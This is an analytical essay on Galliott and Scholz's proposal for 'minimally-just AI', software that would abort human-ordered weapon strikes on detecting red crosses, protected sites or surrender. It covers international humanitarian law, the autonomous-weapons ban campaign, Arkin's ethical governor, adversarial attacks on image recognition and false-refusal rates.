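# Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz's proposal for "minimally-just AI" in weapons

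## The dispute over autonomous weapons before 2018

Minimally-just AI, or MinAI, is a proposed function for weapons that would call off a strike when the weapon detects something the law protects, such as a red cross, a hospital at a known location or a person surrendering. The Australian researchers Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz proposed it in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), an article in the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*. They held that we have a moral duty to build this narrow function, but not to build machines that reason about the ethics of force in general.

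Galliott and Scholz were answering people who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense adopted a definition in nearly those words in November 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the department's revised 2023 directive kept the definition and removed only the word "human" before "operator".

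A weapon is autonomous if it picks its own target, however sophisticated it is otherwise. A drone that patrols an area and fires on whatever its software classifies as a tank is autonomous, but a missile that flies to coordinates an officer has entered is not, even if its guidance is very good. In Galliott and Scholz's design, the target comes from outside the weapon and the software can only cancel the strike. A missile could therefore carry MinAI without being an autonomous weapon, which bears on how much they really disagreed with the ban campaign.

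### The rules on protected people and objects

The list of things a MinAI weapon would spare comes from international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

The basic rule of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is distinction (Article 48). Armed forces must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against the military ones. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A school can therefore be a lawful target while soldiers fire from it, but not after they leave. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian and that a school, house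 or place of worship has no military use. Proportionality forbids an attack even on a military objective if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military gain.

Some people and things also have special protection. Article 12 covers medical units, and Article 53 covers historic monuments and places of worship that belong to a people's heritage. The red cross and red crescent emblems make a medical unit's protected status visible from a distance, but they do not create it. Article 12 does not require a unit to display the emblem, so attacking an unmarked field hospital is as unlawful as attacking a marked one. A civilian medical unit can lose its protection by committing acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian work, though normally only after it ignores a warning. The emblem is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of legal status for a machine that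 looks for it.

Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight: those who are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot fight back because of wounds or sickness. They are protected only as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Galliott and Scholz write of "sites that are hors de combat", but in the Protocol the term applies to people.

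Article 57 contains the rule closest to what Galliott and Scholz want a weapon to do. It requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection. That duty falls on people, who can fulfil it only while they can still see the target and stop the weapon.

Two other articles matter to the 2018 argument. Article 37 bans perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection, such as by pretending to surrender and then opening fire. Ordinary trickery such as camouflage and decoys remains lawful. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army course text, notes that Article 37 covers only deceptions that end in death, injury or capture, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross could not win support for an absolute ban. Article 38 separately prohibits any improper use of the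 emblems. Galliott and Scholz classify painting a red cross on a lawful target, to ward off attack, as perfidy under Article 37. The act is illegal either way, but Article 38 fits it better if nobody uses the false emblem to kill, injure or capture an enemy.

Article 36 requires each member state, when it studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses how to conduct the review. Galliott and Scholz write that reviewers customarily examine the weapon's technical performance and assume that humans will decide when to use it. That assumption does not fully hold when software makes part of the decision.

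### The campaign for a ban

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report calling on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had formed the month before, according to its *About us* page. It went public in April 2013, after a conference of 60 representatives of 33 organisations from ten countries (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). Its coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had earlier worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. The campaign demanded a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

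The campaign took this demand to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose member states meet in Geneva. They held three informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

The fullest statement of the case against autonomous weapons from before 2018 is Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic as a point-by-point reply to 16 objections. Much of it concerns judgement. Telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier trying to surrender, often requires reading intention from tone of voice, facial expression or movement, and Human Rights Watch doubted that programmers could ever reproduce this ability reliably. Proportionality looked harder still, because the usual legal test is whether a reasonable military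 commander would have launched the attack, which depends on circumstances that no programmer can list in advance.

Some defenders of the technology had argued that commanders could confine autonomous weapons to easy settings, such as deserts or the deep sea. Human Rights Watch answered that supporters of cluster munitions had also described lawful uses against isolated targets in the desert, but armies later used the munitions in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

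The doubt about judgement is a forecast about technology and could be wrong. The campaign also had an argument that does not depend on how well the machines perform. On this view, only a being that can grasp what a life is worth and can feel compassion or reluctance should decide to kill. A machine can do neither, so letting one decide offends human dignity even when it hits the right target. Human Rights Watch (2018) concluded that no technical improvement could solve the problem. Evidence that robots make fewer mistakes than soldiers will not move people who accept this argument. But the argument will be hard to accept for anyone who thinks that the victims' interest in not being killed by mistake comes first.

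The remaining argument concerns accountability. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians whom nobody meant to attack. The machine cannot be guilty of a crime, because it has no criminal intent and cannot be meaningfully punished. The commander gave no order to kill those people. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by subordinates, but only if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act, and that rule is hard to apply to a machine's unforeseen behaviour. The programmer neither intended nor foresaw the deaths. The legal immunity of governments and their contractors would often obstruct a civil suit against the manufacturer. Human Rights Watch concluded that nobody would answer for the killing, victims would go without redress, and the law would become a weaker deterrent.

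The moral and accountability arguments are about machines that choose whom to kill. MinAI makes no such choice, because it can only call off a human's strike. The doubt about judgement still partly applies, since a weapon that must recognise a surrender faces the same problem of reading human intention.

### The letter of 2 November 2017

Galliott and Scholz set out to answer a letter to Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, titled *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017). According to the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2017), 122 researchers signed it, including Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the university, and Robert Sparrow, a Monash University philosopher who had written one of the early papers on responsibility for "killer robots". The signatories asked Turnbull to make Australia the 20th country to support a ban at the CCW meeting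 later that month, and to work for a new treaty. Canadian researchers sent their own prime minister a parallel letter on the same day, the *Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017). Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning.

Walsh's own worry was more practical than the letter's language about moral leadership. He wrote in The Conversation that he feared "stupid AI" more than smart AI, because armies would hand life-or-death decisions to software that could not yet make them correctly. In the longer term, when the software had improved, he feared that the weapons would destabilise relations between states.

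Julie Bishop, the foreign minister, replied for the government that a pre-emptive ban would be premature, according to *Open Letter to PM of Australia*, a university web page about the letter. She committed Australia to Article 36 reviews and to some "human interaction" with autonomous weapons in every case.

Galliott and Scholz say that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots sent the letter and that its signatories want "a complete ban on AI in weapons". Both claims are doubtful. The signatories backed the campaign's goal but wrote as members of the Australian AI research community. They oppose "weaponizing AI" without qualification in the heading and one sentence, but their request covers only lethal autonomous weapons, which they describe as systems that remove meaningful human control over judging whether a target is legitimate and over using lethal force. A missile that a human aims and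 that software can only abort does not fit that description, so Australia could have joined the ban and still fitted MinAI to the missiles its forces aim. The warning that a ban might block life-saving technology is therefore a good objection to a ban on all AI in weapons, but not to the ban the signatories requested.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was by contrast convinced that robots could "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of", though he did not expect them to behave perfectly in battle. Course slides from Tufts University reproduce the line, which dates from 2009. That year, with funding from the US Army Research Office, he and two colleagues built a prototype of what he called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The software checks each lethal action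 a robot proposes against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a force may fire on a given mission.

When the robot's control software proposes an action, such as firing on a convoy, the governor turns sensor data and mission information into true-or-false statements. These cover, for example, whether the target is identified with enough certainty, whether it is inside the authorised zone, and whether a hospital is close by. The governor then tests the statements against a stored set of prohibitions and blocks the shot if any prohibition is violated. If none is, it checks for a rule that requires force, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and blocks the shot if there is no such rule.

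An action that passes both tests is then checked for proportionality. The governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that destroys the target with the least harm to anything else, then compares that harm with an allowance based on the target's importance. On the prototype's five-point scale, a target of importance 1 justified no collateral damage, importance 2 justified a low level, and only importance 5 justified a high level. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration. If a combination falls within the allowance, the robot may fire; otherwise the governor blocks the shot. When a rule prevents firing, the governor also identifies the rule so that the robot or its commander can plan again.

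The team tested this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone detected enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, and it allowed the strike even though the people in the taxi might die.

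Both outcomes depend on sensors one day distinguishing combatants from civilians accurately and reporting how certain the identification is, an assumption Arkin's team stated openly. The simulation tested only the reasoning that follows identification. Human Rights Watch thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would ever design such a system, and argued that a machine following algorithms would still not be a moral agent, because it could not be at fault for what it did.

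Galliott and Scholz call Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of maximally-just AI, or MaxAI, a system that reasons about the whole range of permitted, forbidden and required uses of force. They thought reasoning on that scale was prone to error, especially when weighing proportionality. Their minimally-just AI, or MinAI, keeps roughly the list of prohibitions, cut down to a few items and applied to strikes that humans have ordered. A MinAI weapon carries out the strike unless it detects a reason to stop, whereas Arkin's governor holds fire unless it finds a reason to shoot.

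### The authors

Galliott and Scholz came to the dispute from the defence sector. In 2018 Galliott led the Values in Defence and Security Technology Group at UNSW Canberra, the part of the University of New South Wales that teaches at the Australian Defence Force Academy. He had been an officer in the Royal Australian Navy and a research fellow of the Australian Army, and had published books on the ethics of military robots and of spying. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), an exchange with the philosopher John Forge, he mentioned his work for military forces "foreign and domestic".

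Scholz, an electrical engineer, was chief scientist of the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, a non-profit company that runs projects with industry for the Australian Department of Defence. He also led research on autonomous systems at Defence Science and Technology, the government's defence research agency. His employers thus had a direct interest in whether Australia would accept limits on such systems, and he was well placed to know what a missile's seeker could recognise.

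## The proposal and the moral argument, 2018 to 2021

### How the weapon would work

In the design Galliott and Scholz published in 2018, people choose the target through the ordinary military targeting process and pass it to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, its seeker, the sensor that guides it, scans the area the strike will affect. Software compares what the seeker picks up with the short list of protected emblems, places and signs of surrender, including radio beacons. If something on the list turns up unexpectedly, the weapon abandons the target order and follows a "failsafe specification". It also logs the event for investigators to review.

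An "elementary suppressor" can stop lethal action that a human has ordered. Engineers hard-code its few rules, so the software has little to interpret.

One of the incidents that Galliott and Scholz mention is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. Suppose planners have confirmed that the bridge is a military objective and that no train is due. A crew releases the bomb from many kilometres away. Ten seconds before impact, a train comes round a bend and onto the bridge. The crew may not see it, or may see it too late to act. The software in the seeker classifies it as a passenger train, finds nothing in the mission data about a train, and triggers the failsafe, so the passengers survive and the bridge stays up. Galliott and Scholz do not define the failsafe. It could steer the bomb into the river or let it land without exploding, and either would carry some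 risk to people nearby.

The case for MinAI is strongest in examples like this one, where the planners made no mistake. The facts changed too late for anyone to act on them, so nobody could cancel the attack, as Article 57 requires. A weapon that can cancel its own attack adds a few seconds in which that duty can be met, which more careful planning could not do.

However, the example does not quite fit the design. A passenger train displays no protected emblem, occupies no fixed location and cannot surrender, so nothing on the list would make the software stop the strike. Engineers would have to add trains to the list and decide which ones to protect, since a train carrying tanks is a lawful target. Even with passengers aboard, the law might allow the strike if the bridge was important enough to make it proportionate. A rule that spares every train would avoid that judgement, but it would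 also block some lawful strikes. A few such rules would be workable, but a long list would bring back the complexity that Galliott and Scholz wanted to avoid.

To guard against deception, Galliott and Scholz added the condition that the protected thing must be unexpected. An enemy who knows about the software could paint a red cross on an ammunition depot. If planners learn of the trick, they can allow for the cross in advance and the weapon will ignore it. But this lets planners switch off part of the suppressor, so its rules are less fixed than "hard-coded" suggests.

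### Why they preferred MinAI to MaxAI

Galliott and Scholz concede that MaxAI has one advantage. It could carry out an attack that morality demands, even if its engineers never foresaw the situation. If gunmen were about to massacre a village, for example, a MaxAI weapon could work out that it ought to fire on them. A MinAI weapon could only carry out its order or abort.

The bridge example shows the disadvantage. Arkin's governor, which Galliott and Scholz used as their model of MaxAI, would weigh the harm to the passengers against the bridge's importance. If someone had set the permitted level of harm too high, the governor would approve the strike and the passengers would die. MinAI software does not make this comparison. If it wrongly detects a train, the bridge survives, and if it misses a real one, the passengers are no worse off than with an ordinary bomb. Galliott and Scholz thought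 machines that manage conflicts between interests were more likely to introduce fatal errors of their own. They also thought MinAI stayed closer to human moral agency, because people choose the target and write the few rules that can stop the strike.

Galliott and Scholz defended MinAI as a hedge, in answer to the objection that AI is improving and the money should go to more capable machines. AlphaGo and Libratus, programs that beat the best human players of Go and poker, had encouraged predictions of artificial general intelligence within 20 to 30 years. Galliott and Scholz contrasted these successes with accidents involving self-driving vehicles and failures such as Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after it picked up racist and sexual language from users. They argued that neural networks, the pattern-learning systems behind the successes, do well in controlled settings but are risky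 on roads and in war, partly because they cannot easily track their own reasoning. They also argued that commanders who relied on these systems might lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves, which would make it hard to go back to simpler systems. And they thought a computer powerful enough for general intelligence might be too big or expensive for a disposable weapon.

Progress since 2018 has made Galliott and Scholz's view of general intelligence look too cautious, but their worry about commanders losing practice is still relevant. Their criticism of neural networks is a bigger problem for their proposal, because it also applies to MinAI. They acknowledge that the best object-recognition systems are neural networks, and a missile that has to recognize a red cross must work in the same conditions. They have not shown that MinAI's parts are more reliable, so their preference for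 it depends on its mistakes doing less harm.

### The moral argument

Galliott and Scholz do not number the steps of their argument, but it comes to this:

1. Armed forces using existing weapons kill protected people and destroy protected places by mistake, and some of these mistakes are preventable.
2. Software that recognises a few emblems, places and signs of surrender could prevent some of them with technology that already exists.
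3. Software that can only block strikes adds little new danger.
4. People who can prevent grave harm while adding little danger have a duty to do so. (This step is unstated.)
5. So we have a duty to build MinAI.
6. MaxAI could cause fatal errors of its own, and nobody knows whether it will work. Building it is therefore supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires, and may even be unethical.

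They support the claim about preventable mistakes only with a list of the kinds of incident that appear in the news. Half the list has nothing to do with mistakes in war: shootings with a stolen police handgun, mass shootings in American schools, and drivers who run down pedestrians. They also propose a lock, separate from the suppressor, that would stop unauthorised people from firing at humans and might help with the stolen handgun. The remaining incidents are bombs on religious sites, the train on the bridge and a missile that hits a Red Cross facility.

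Devitt, Scholz and colleagues later provided better evidence in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021). They cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. Some followed a deliberate decision that the military gain was worth the harm to civilians, but the vast majority came from human error, with people missing signs that civilians were present or mistaking civilians for combatants. Devitt and colleagues found similar errors in the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and in the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals were on no-strike lists, but the Afghan strike and most of those in Yemen were cases of dynamic targeting, in which forces attack at short notice and may not consult such lists properly. A weapon system that carried the list could have checked the target's coordinates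 against it instantly, without image recognition.

The same evidence suggests that MinAI would address only a small part of the problem. Most of the errors seem to have involved ordinary civilians, who had no emblem, registered location or raised hands to identify them as protected. Often someone had mistaken a person's actions for hostile ones, or had linked intelligence to the wrong person or place. MinAI has no rule for such cases, and writing one would require the kind of judgement that Galliott and Scholz wanted to keep out of the machine.

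Devitt and colleagues address the claim that a blocking function adds little danger with a table of eight cases, which vary by whether the target is protected, whether the operator thinks it is, and whether the machine detects protection. The machine changes the outcome in only two of them. In one, the operator mistakes a protected target for a lawful one, and the machine detects the protection and stops the strike. In the other, the operator correctly judges the target lawful, but the machine wrongly detects protection and stops the strike, so the military objective fails. Devitt and colleagues therefore call the function a safety net, and they expect wrongful aborts to be infrequent unless an enemy causes them deliberately.

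This supports the claim for people at the target, but it leaves out everyone else. If MinAI wrongly aborts a strike on a rocket launcher that is firing on a town, people in the town can die. A commander whose missile aborts may also send a second one without the software. The danger that MinAI adds depends on how often it aborts wrongly and on which strikes it stops, and Galliott and Scholz estimated neither.

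The table also has no case for an operator who sees that a target is protected and attacks anyway. The 2018 design has the same gap, because the suppressor reacts only to something unexpected, and a commander who sets out to destroy a mosque expects to find one there. Yet attacks on religious sites are among the incidents that Galliott and Scholz give as reasons for building the suppressor. They do suggest programming the locations of religious sites, schools and hospitals into weapons. If commanders could not override the restriction on attacking these sites, the software would stop deliberate attacks too, but it would also shield soldiers firing from inside a mosque, which is then a lawful target. If commanders could override it, the software would again stop only accidents. Galliott and Scholz do not choose between these versions, though the condition about the unexpected fits only the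 one that commanders can override.

The argument therefore works best for armed forces that are trying to obey the law. Devitt and colleagues stated this limit more clearly. They held that compliance requires awareness of what is protected, the intent to spare it and the ability to do so, and they concentrated on awareness. They treated the Russian and Syrian attacks on medical facilities, which the New York Times had found to be intentional, as a separate problem. Galliott and Scholz do not say whether the log in their 2018 design would record which protected objects the planners had marked as expected. If it did, it might discourage some deliberate attacks.

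Even if MinAI would prevent some deaths, it does not follow that anyone must build it. That conclusion depends on a principle like the unstated fourth step and on a comparison with other uses of the money. An army might save more lives by improving its no-strike lists or by approving strikes more slowly. Galliott and Scholz do not make this comparison or say whether governments, manufacturers or engineers have the duty to build it.

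A narrower duty is easier to defend. Anyone who fires a missile is responsible for where it lands, and leaving out a cheap addition that would keep it from hitting a hospital is careless. The law also supports this duty, since Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. An army that owned missiles both with and without MinAI would often have to use the ones with it. But that duty only covers the use of MinAI that is already available, and Galliott and Scholz needed to show that there was a duty to develop it.

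Galliott and Scholz's claim about MaxAI is also shaky. They call MaxAI supererogatory but add that it may prove unethical. An unethical act cannot be supererogatory, so they probably mean that MaxAI is optional at best. Even this depends on the state of the technology. If a MaxAI system one day made fewer fatal mistakes than human commanders with MinAI missiles, the principle that creates a duty to build MinAI would also create a duty to build MaxAI. Someone who objects in principle to machines deciding to kill could reject that conclusion. But apart from a brief remark about human agency, Galliott and Scholz object to MaxAI because it is unreliable and unproven, and better engineering could remove that objection.

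### The ban and the Article 36 standard

Galliott and Scholz linked their warning that a ban could block life-saving technology to a wider disdain for simple technical solutions, which they saw in the campaigns against nuclear weapons and landmines. The United States never joined the Ottawa treaty against anti-personnel mines and instead chose mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Galliott and Scholz consider these much less of a problem in clearly marked zones such as the one between the two Koreas. The comparison is imperfect because the Ottawa treaty also prohibits self-destructing anti-personnel mines. The United States therefore had to choose between the treaty and the technical solution, whereas Australia could have had both the ban and MinAI.

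They also wanted a common standard for MinAI, which states would apply through Article 36 reviews. According to the 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, a state must review a weapon again if it modifies the weapon in a way that alters its function, so fitting MinAI to a missile would already require a new review. Reviewers would also have to assess the decisions built into the software. States normally choose their own method of review, but Galliott and Scholz suggested that the International Committee of the Red Cross might want to prescribe one for MinAI, and that the ability to detect protected objects and avoid attacking them could become a recommended standard. They cited as a precedent the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, an agreement against certain explosive projectiles. Its parties reserved the right to reach a further understanding whenever someone drew up "a precise proposition"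 in view of future improvements in weapons. Galliott and Scholz argued that MinAI was such a proposition.

States would also share their code and data, including pictures and video of red crosses in realistic conditions. This would make MinAI cheap for countries that could not otherwise afford it, let testers find and repair its weaknesses, and put moral pressure on defence companies that ignored the shared material.

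Article 36 is a weak instrument for this purpose. A guided missile without MinAI is ordinarily lawful, so it would pass a review, and the article does not oblige states to share their results with each other. States would need a new agreement to make MinAI compulsory. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, including Scholz, noted in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2022) that reviews typically take place late in a weapon's acquisition, which leaves little room to revise the design. They recommended starting reviews in the early design stages. This would suit MinAI, because a seeker that cannot make out a red cross may be expensive to replace later.

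### Later versions

Earlier in 2018, Scholz and Galliott had presented a version of the journal article, under nearly the same title, at a conference in Adelaide on science for land forces. Scholz's name came first on that version, while Galliott's came first in the journal. A Taiwanese defence ministry periodical printed a Chinese translation in July 2019 as *人工智慧武器化的道德議題* ("Moral Issues in the Weaponisation of AI").

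*The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, a chapter by Galliott and Scholz in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (published online on 9 July 2020), widened the subject to military AI in general, from intelligence and surveillance to lethal force. It kept the distinction between minimally and maximally just AI and added a code for MinAI, with a mission statement and 14 guidelines. The guidelines start with the system's purpose and a positive balance of risks, presumably meaning that it should prevent more harm than it causes. They then cover avoiding ethical dilemmas where possible, managing armed conflict through "mixed initiative agreements" between people and machines, and putting human life first. Under the guidelines, military commanders decide whether to sacrifice specific lives, while machines minimise innocent casualties. Commanders, developers and defence departments are all accountable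 for the weapons. The remaining guidelines cover security, recording transfers of responsibility, humans "on" and "off" the loop (supervising a weapon or leaving it to operate alone), machines that continue to learn, failsafes, and military education.

Some of these guidelines cover gaps in the 2018 article, which said little about failsafes or who would be responsible for a MinAI weapon. Others do not fit MinAI very well. A suppressor can spare a hospital, but minimising innocent casualties requires comparing possible attacks and their likely victims, as Arkin's governor does. The guideline on humans off the loop also seems to allow weapons with more freedom than a missile that a person has aimed. The chapter also acknowledged that MinAI could have harmful consequences, including complacency.

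A similar code appeared in "Ethical Weapons: A Case for AI in Weapons", a chapter in Roach and Eckert's collection *Moral Responsibility in Twenty-First-Century Warfare* (September 2020). The book's library record does not list chapter authors, but this chapter bears signs of Scholz's work. Besides a mission and ethical guidelines, it has a section on whether ethical weapons are feasible, arranged under competency, authority and responsibility. Competency covers intent, capability and awareness, the same three components that Devitt and colleagues credit to a 2005 paper by Scholz and his colleague Lambert. An army could judge an officer under the same headings, but responsibility is the hardest to apply to a weapon, since Galliott and Scholz had accepted in 2018 that machines were unlikely to bear moral responsibility in the near term.

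Scholz was again the first author of "The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons", the fourth chapter of *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which Galliott edited with the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh and the law professor Jens David Ohlin. The new title replaces "moral" with "humanitarian" and "autonomy" with "AI". "AI" is the better word, because a MinAI weapon does not choose its own target. The editors nevertheless put the chapter in a part of the book called "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons".

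Devitt and colleagues said that MinAI could make "life" decisions and MaxAI "life and death" decisions. They used MinAI as the starting point for Protective AI, which would be part of a network that combined machine detections with reports from hospitals, aid organisations and civilians, so it would not depend on a weapon's own sensor. A commander could then learn about a hospital before launching a weapon.

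Roberson and colleagues report that the developers of Athena AI, an Australian targeting tool, built the minimally just approach into the project from its start in 2018. Athena alerts an operator to legally protected people and objects, but it leaves the decision to the operator and cannot abort a strike itself.

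## Whether a weapon can recognise what it must spare

MinAI software can make two kinds of mistake. A missed detection allows a strike on something protected, and a false refusal aborts a lawful strike. An enemy might try to cause either, so Galliott and Scholz devoted part of their 2018 article to countermeasures.

### False emblems and attacks on the sensor

An enemy's simplest countermeasure is to paint a red cross on an ammunition depot. The weapon will ignore the cross if planners have marked it as expected. Galliott and Scholz say that this trick is perfidy and that attackers can check a suspicious site with the Red Cross. They also suggest that wide-area surveillance could detect new crosses, since the emblem is distinctive.

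The legal reply is weak because, as Galliott and Scholz admit, many fighters ignore the law. Checking with the Red Cross is more useful, but it cannot settle every case. Army medical services use the emblem under the authority of their own governments, and Article 12 of Additional Protocol I only invites the warring parties to tell each other where their fixed medical units are. An emblem missing from the Red Cross's records could be fake or could mark a field hospital that opened yesterday. If planners wrongly decide it is fake and mark it as expected, the weapon will ignore a real hospital's emblem.

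The check also takes time. The first missile sent against the depot would abort, and its log would record the reason. Once investigators had confirmed the trick, a second missile could destroy the depot. A painted cross would therefore give a building little lasting protection, but it could save a mobile rocket launcher, which would have time to drive away.

An enemy could also blind or damage the seeker. Galliott and Scholz answer that a target which defends itself in this way is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so it does not need MinAI's protection. But a crew that dazzles an incoming missile to save its launcher may also keep the missile from recognising an ambulance parked nearby, which the strike could harm.

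Galliott and Scholz separately consider an enemy who disables the software to cause a humanitarian disaster. They call this a crime, and add that it could work only if the side using the weapon had already neglected the target's legal status. That is hard to reconcile with their own example of the train on the bridge, since the train can arrive after careful planners have done every check.

### Altered images

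Tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can also make an image-recognition neural network mislabel it, even when a person sees no difference. Galliott and Scholz worried about two uses of these "adversarial examples". Someone could mark a lawful target so that a weapon's seeker detects a red cross where people see nothing, and the weapon wrongly refuses to attack. Or someone could cover a real red cross with marks that look like weathering, so that the software misses it.

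Galliott and Scholz discussed evidence from studies of American stop signs. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered stop signs with what looked like wear and tear, and a neural network labelled every one as a 45 mph speed sign. But Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs*, used software that recognised the signs every time.

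Eykholt's team tested a classifier, which labels a picture that someone has already cropped to show the sign. Lu's team tested a detector, which first has to find the sign in a whole scene. A missile needs a detector, so Galliott and Scholz sided with Lu's team. They found it hard to imagine markings that would defeat a detector at every angle and range and in every light, though they said more research was needed.

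Evidence against this view already existed. A few months before their article appeared, Eykholt's team extended the attack to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), and one detector missed the altered signs in most frames of an outdoor video. The weakness is still a concern for military software. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists stickers on stop signs among the known ways to mislead such systems.

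A missile's seeker takes many pictures as it approaches, so it can miss a red cross in most of them and still abort the strike if one sighting is enough. To hide the cross, an enemy would have to fool the software in every picture. The same rule would let an enemy stop a strike by making the software see a fake cross in just one picture. Engineers could make faking harder by requiring several sightings in a row, but that would also make a real cross easier to hide.

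Galliott and Scholz's plan to publish MinAI's code and data would help both testers and enemies by letting them try out markings on the real software.

Ordinary battlefield conditions may cause more errors than trickery. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that the best models often outperform people on specific image tasks when the training and test data closely match, but their performance can fall quickly when real scenes differ from the training data. A red cross may be dirty, torn or half hidden by smoke. Many seekers also work in infrared, where a painted cross at the same temperature as the roof around it may barely show.

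### How often the weapon would be wrong

Galliott and Scholz describe MinAI's rules as hard-coded, and a rule such as "abort if there is an unexpected red cross" can be written in a line or two of code. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, point out that engineers can build a legal rule into software only if the rule is clear enough, and this one is. But the software also has to recognise a red cross, which it learns to do from examples. A neural network typically outputs a score, such as 0.7, and engineers choose the score at which the weapon aborts, which the law does not specify. Lowering that threshold makes the weapon miss fewer red crosses but abort more often when there is none.

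The consequences depend heavily on how rare protected objects are. In an invented example, commanders order 1,000 strikes, and an unexpected protected object is in view in 10 of them. The suppressor catches 90% of these objects, but it also aborts 2% of the other 990 strikes. It therefore prevents 9 errors, misses 1 and aborts about 20 lawful strikes. Only about 31% of its refusals are justified, even though about 98% of its decisions are correct. The table compares this example with two variations.

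| Invented case, per 1,000 strikes | Errors prevented | Errors missed | Lawful strikes aborted | Share of refusals justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 protected objects, 2% of other strikes aborted | 9 | 1 | about 20 | 31% |
| 10 protected objects, 0.2% of other strikes aborted | 9 | 1 | about 2 | 82% |
| 1 protected object, 2% of other strikes aborted | 0.9 on average | 0.1 on average | about 20 | 4% |

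A suppressor could still be worth having even if most of the strikes it blocks are lawful. In the first case, an army loses about two lawful strikes for each error it avoids. That is worthwhile if the errors are strikes on hospitals and the lost targets are depots that will still be there the next day, but not if the lost targets are launchers firing on a town.

The problem in the last row especially affects careful armies, because the better they plan, the fewer unexpected protected objects there will be and the larger the share of refusals that are false. Commanders who find that more than nine refusals in ten are mistakes will want to switch the software off. The software would need a very low rate of false refusals to be useful to them, and engineers may only be able to achieve that by accepting more missed detections.

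### Surrender

Surrender is probably the hardest thing on MinAI's list to recognise. Sparrow's article on autonomous weapons, *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), explains why. Part of the difficulty is perception. A machine may be able to pick out a soldier, but it is much harder to tell that the soldier has dropped a weapon, left cover and raised both hands.

The other difficulty is that signals of surrender vary between countries and between types of military unit, so recognising a surrender means recognising an intention. Sparrow says that people who surrender have three intentions: to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so clear that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third matters because a sincere and clear signal of surrender is itself the surrender, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise, and it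 turns a lawful target into a protected person.

If a weapon cannot tell a real surrender from a false one, enemy troops can also fake surrender, raising their hands whenever it comes near and fighting again when it leaves. Even honest surrenders would cause problems, because a machine cannot take prisoners. Sparrow thought that soldiers who had surrendered to a machine with nobody nearby to take them into custody would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Armies might then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

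These arguments are weaker against MinAI than against autonomous weapons. A MinAI missile that fails to detect a surrender does no more harm than an ordinary missile, which cannot detect one. But fake surrenders are a worse problem for MinAI than painted crosses. Planners can mark a painted cross as expected, but a surrender is always unexpected, because nobody may order a strike on troops known to have surrendered. If planners programmed the weapon to ignore raised hands because a unit had faked surrender before, they would come close to ordering that there be no survivors, which Article 40 of Additional Protocol I forbids.

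People rarely see a fast missile in time to surrender to it, so this part of MinAI would be more useful in drones that circle over a target. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones, but human crews were watching the video and understood what the soldiers meant. Surrendering to a machine that people are monitoring is a much easier problem than the one Sparrow described.

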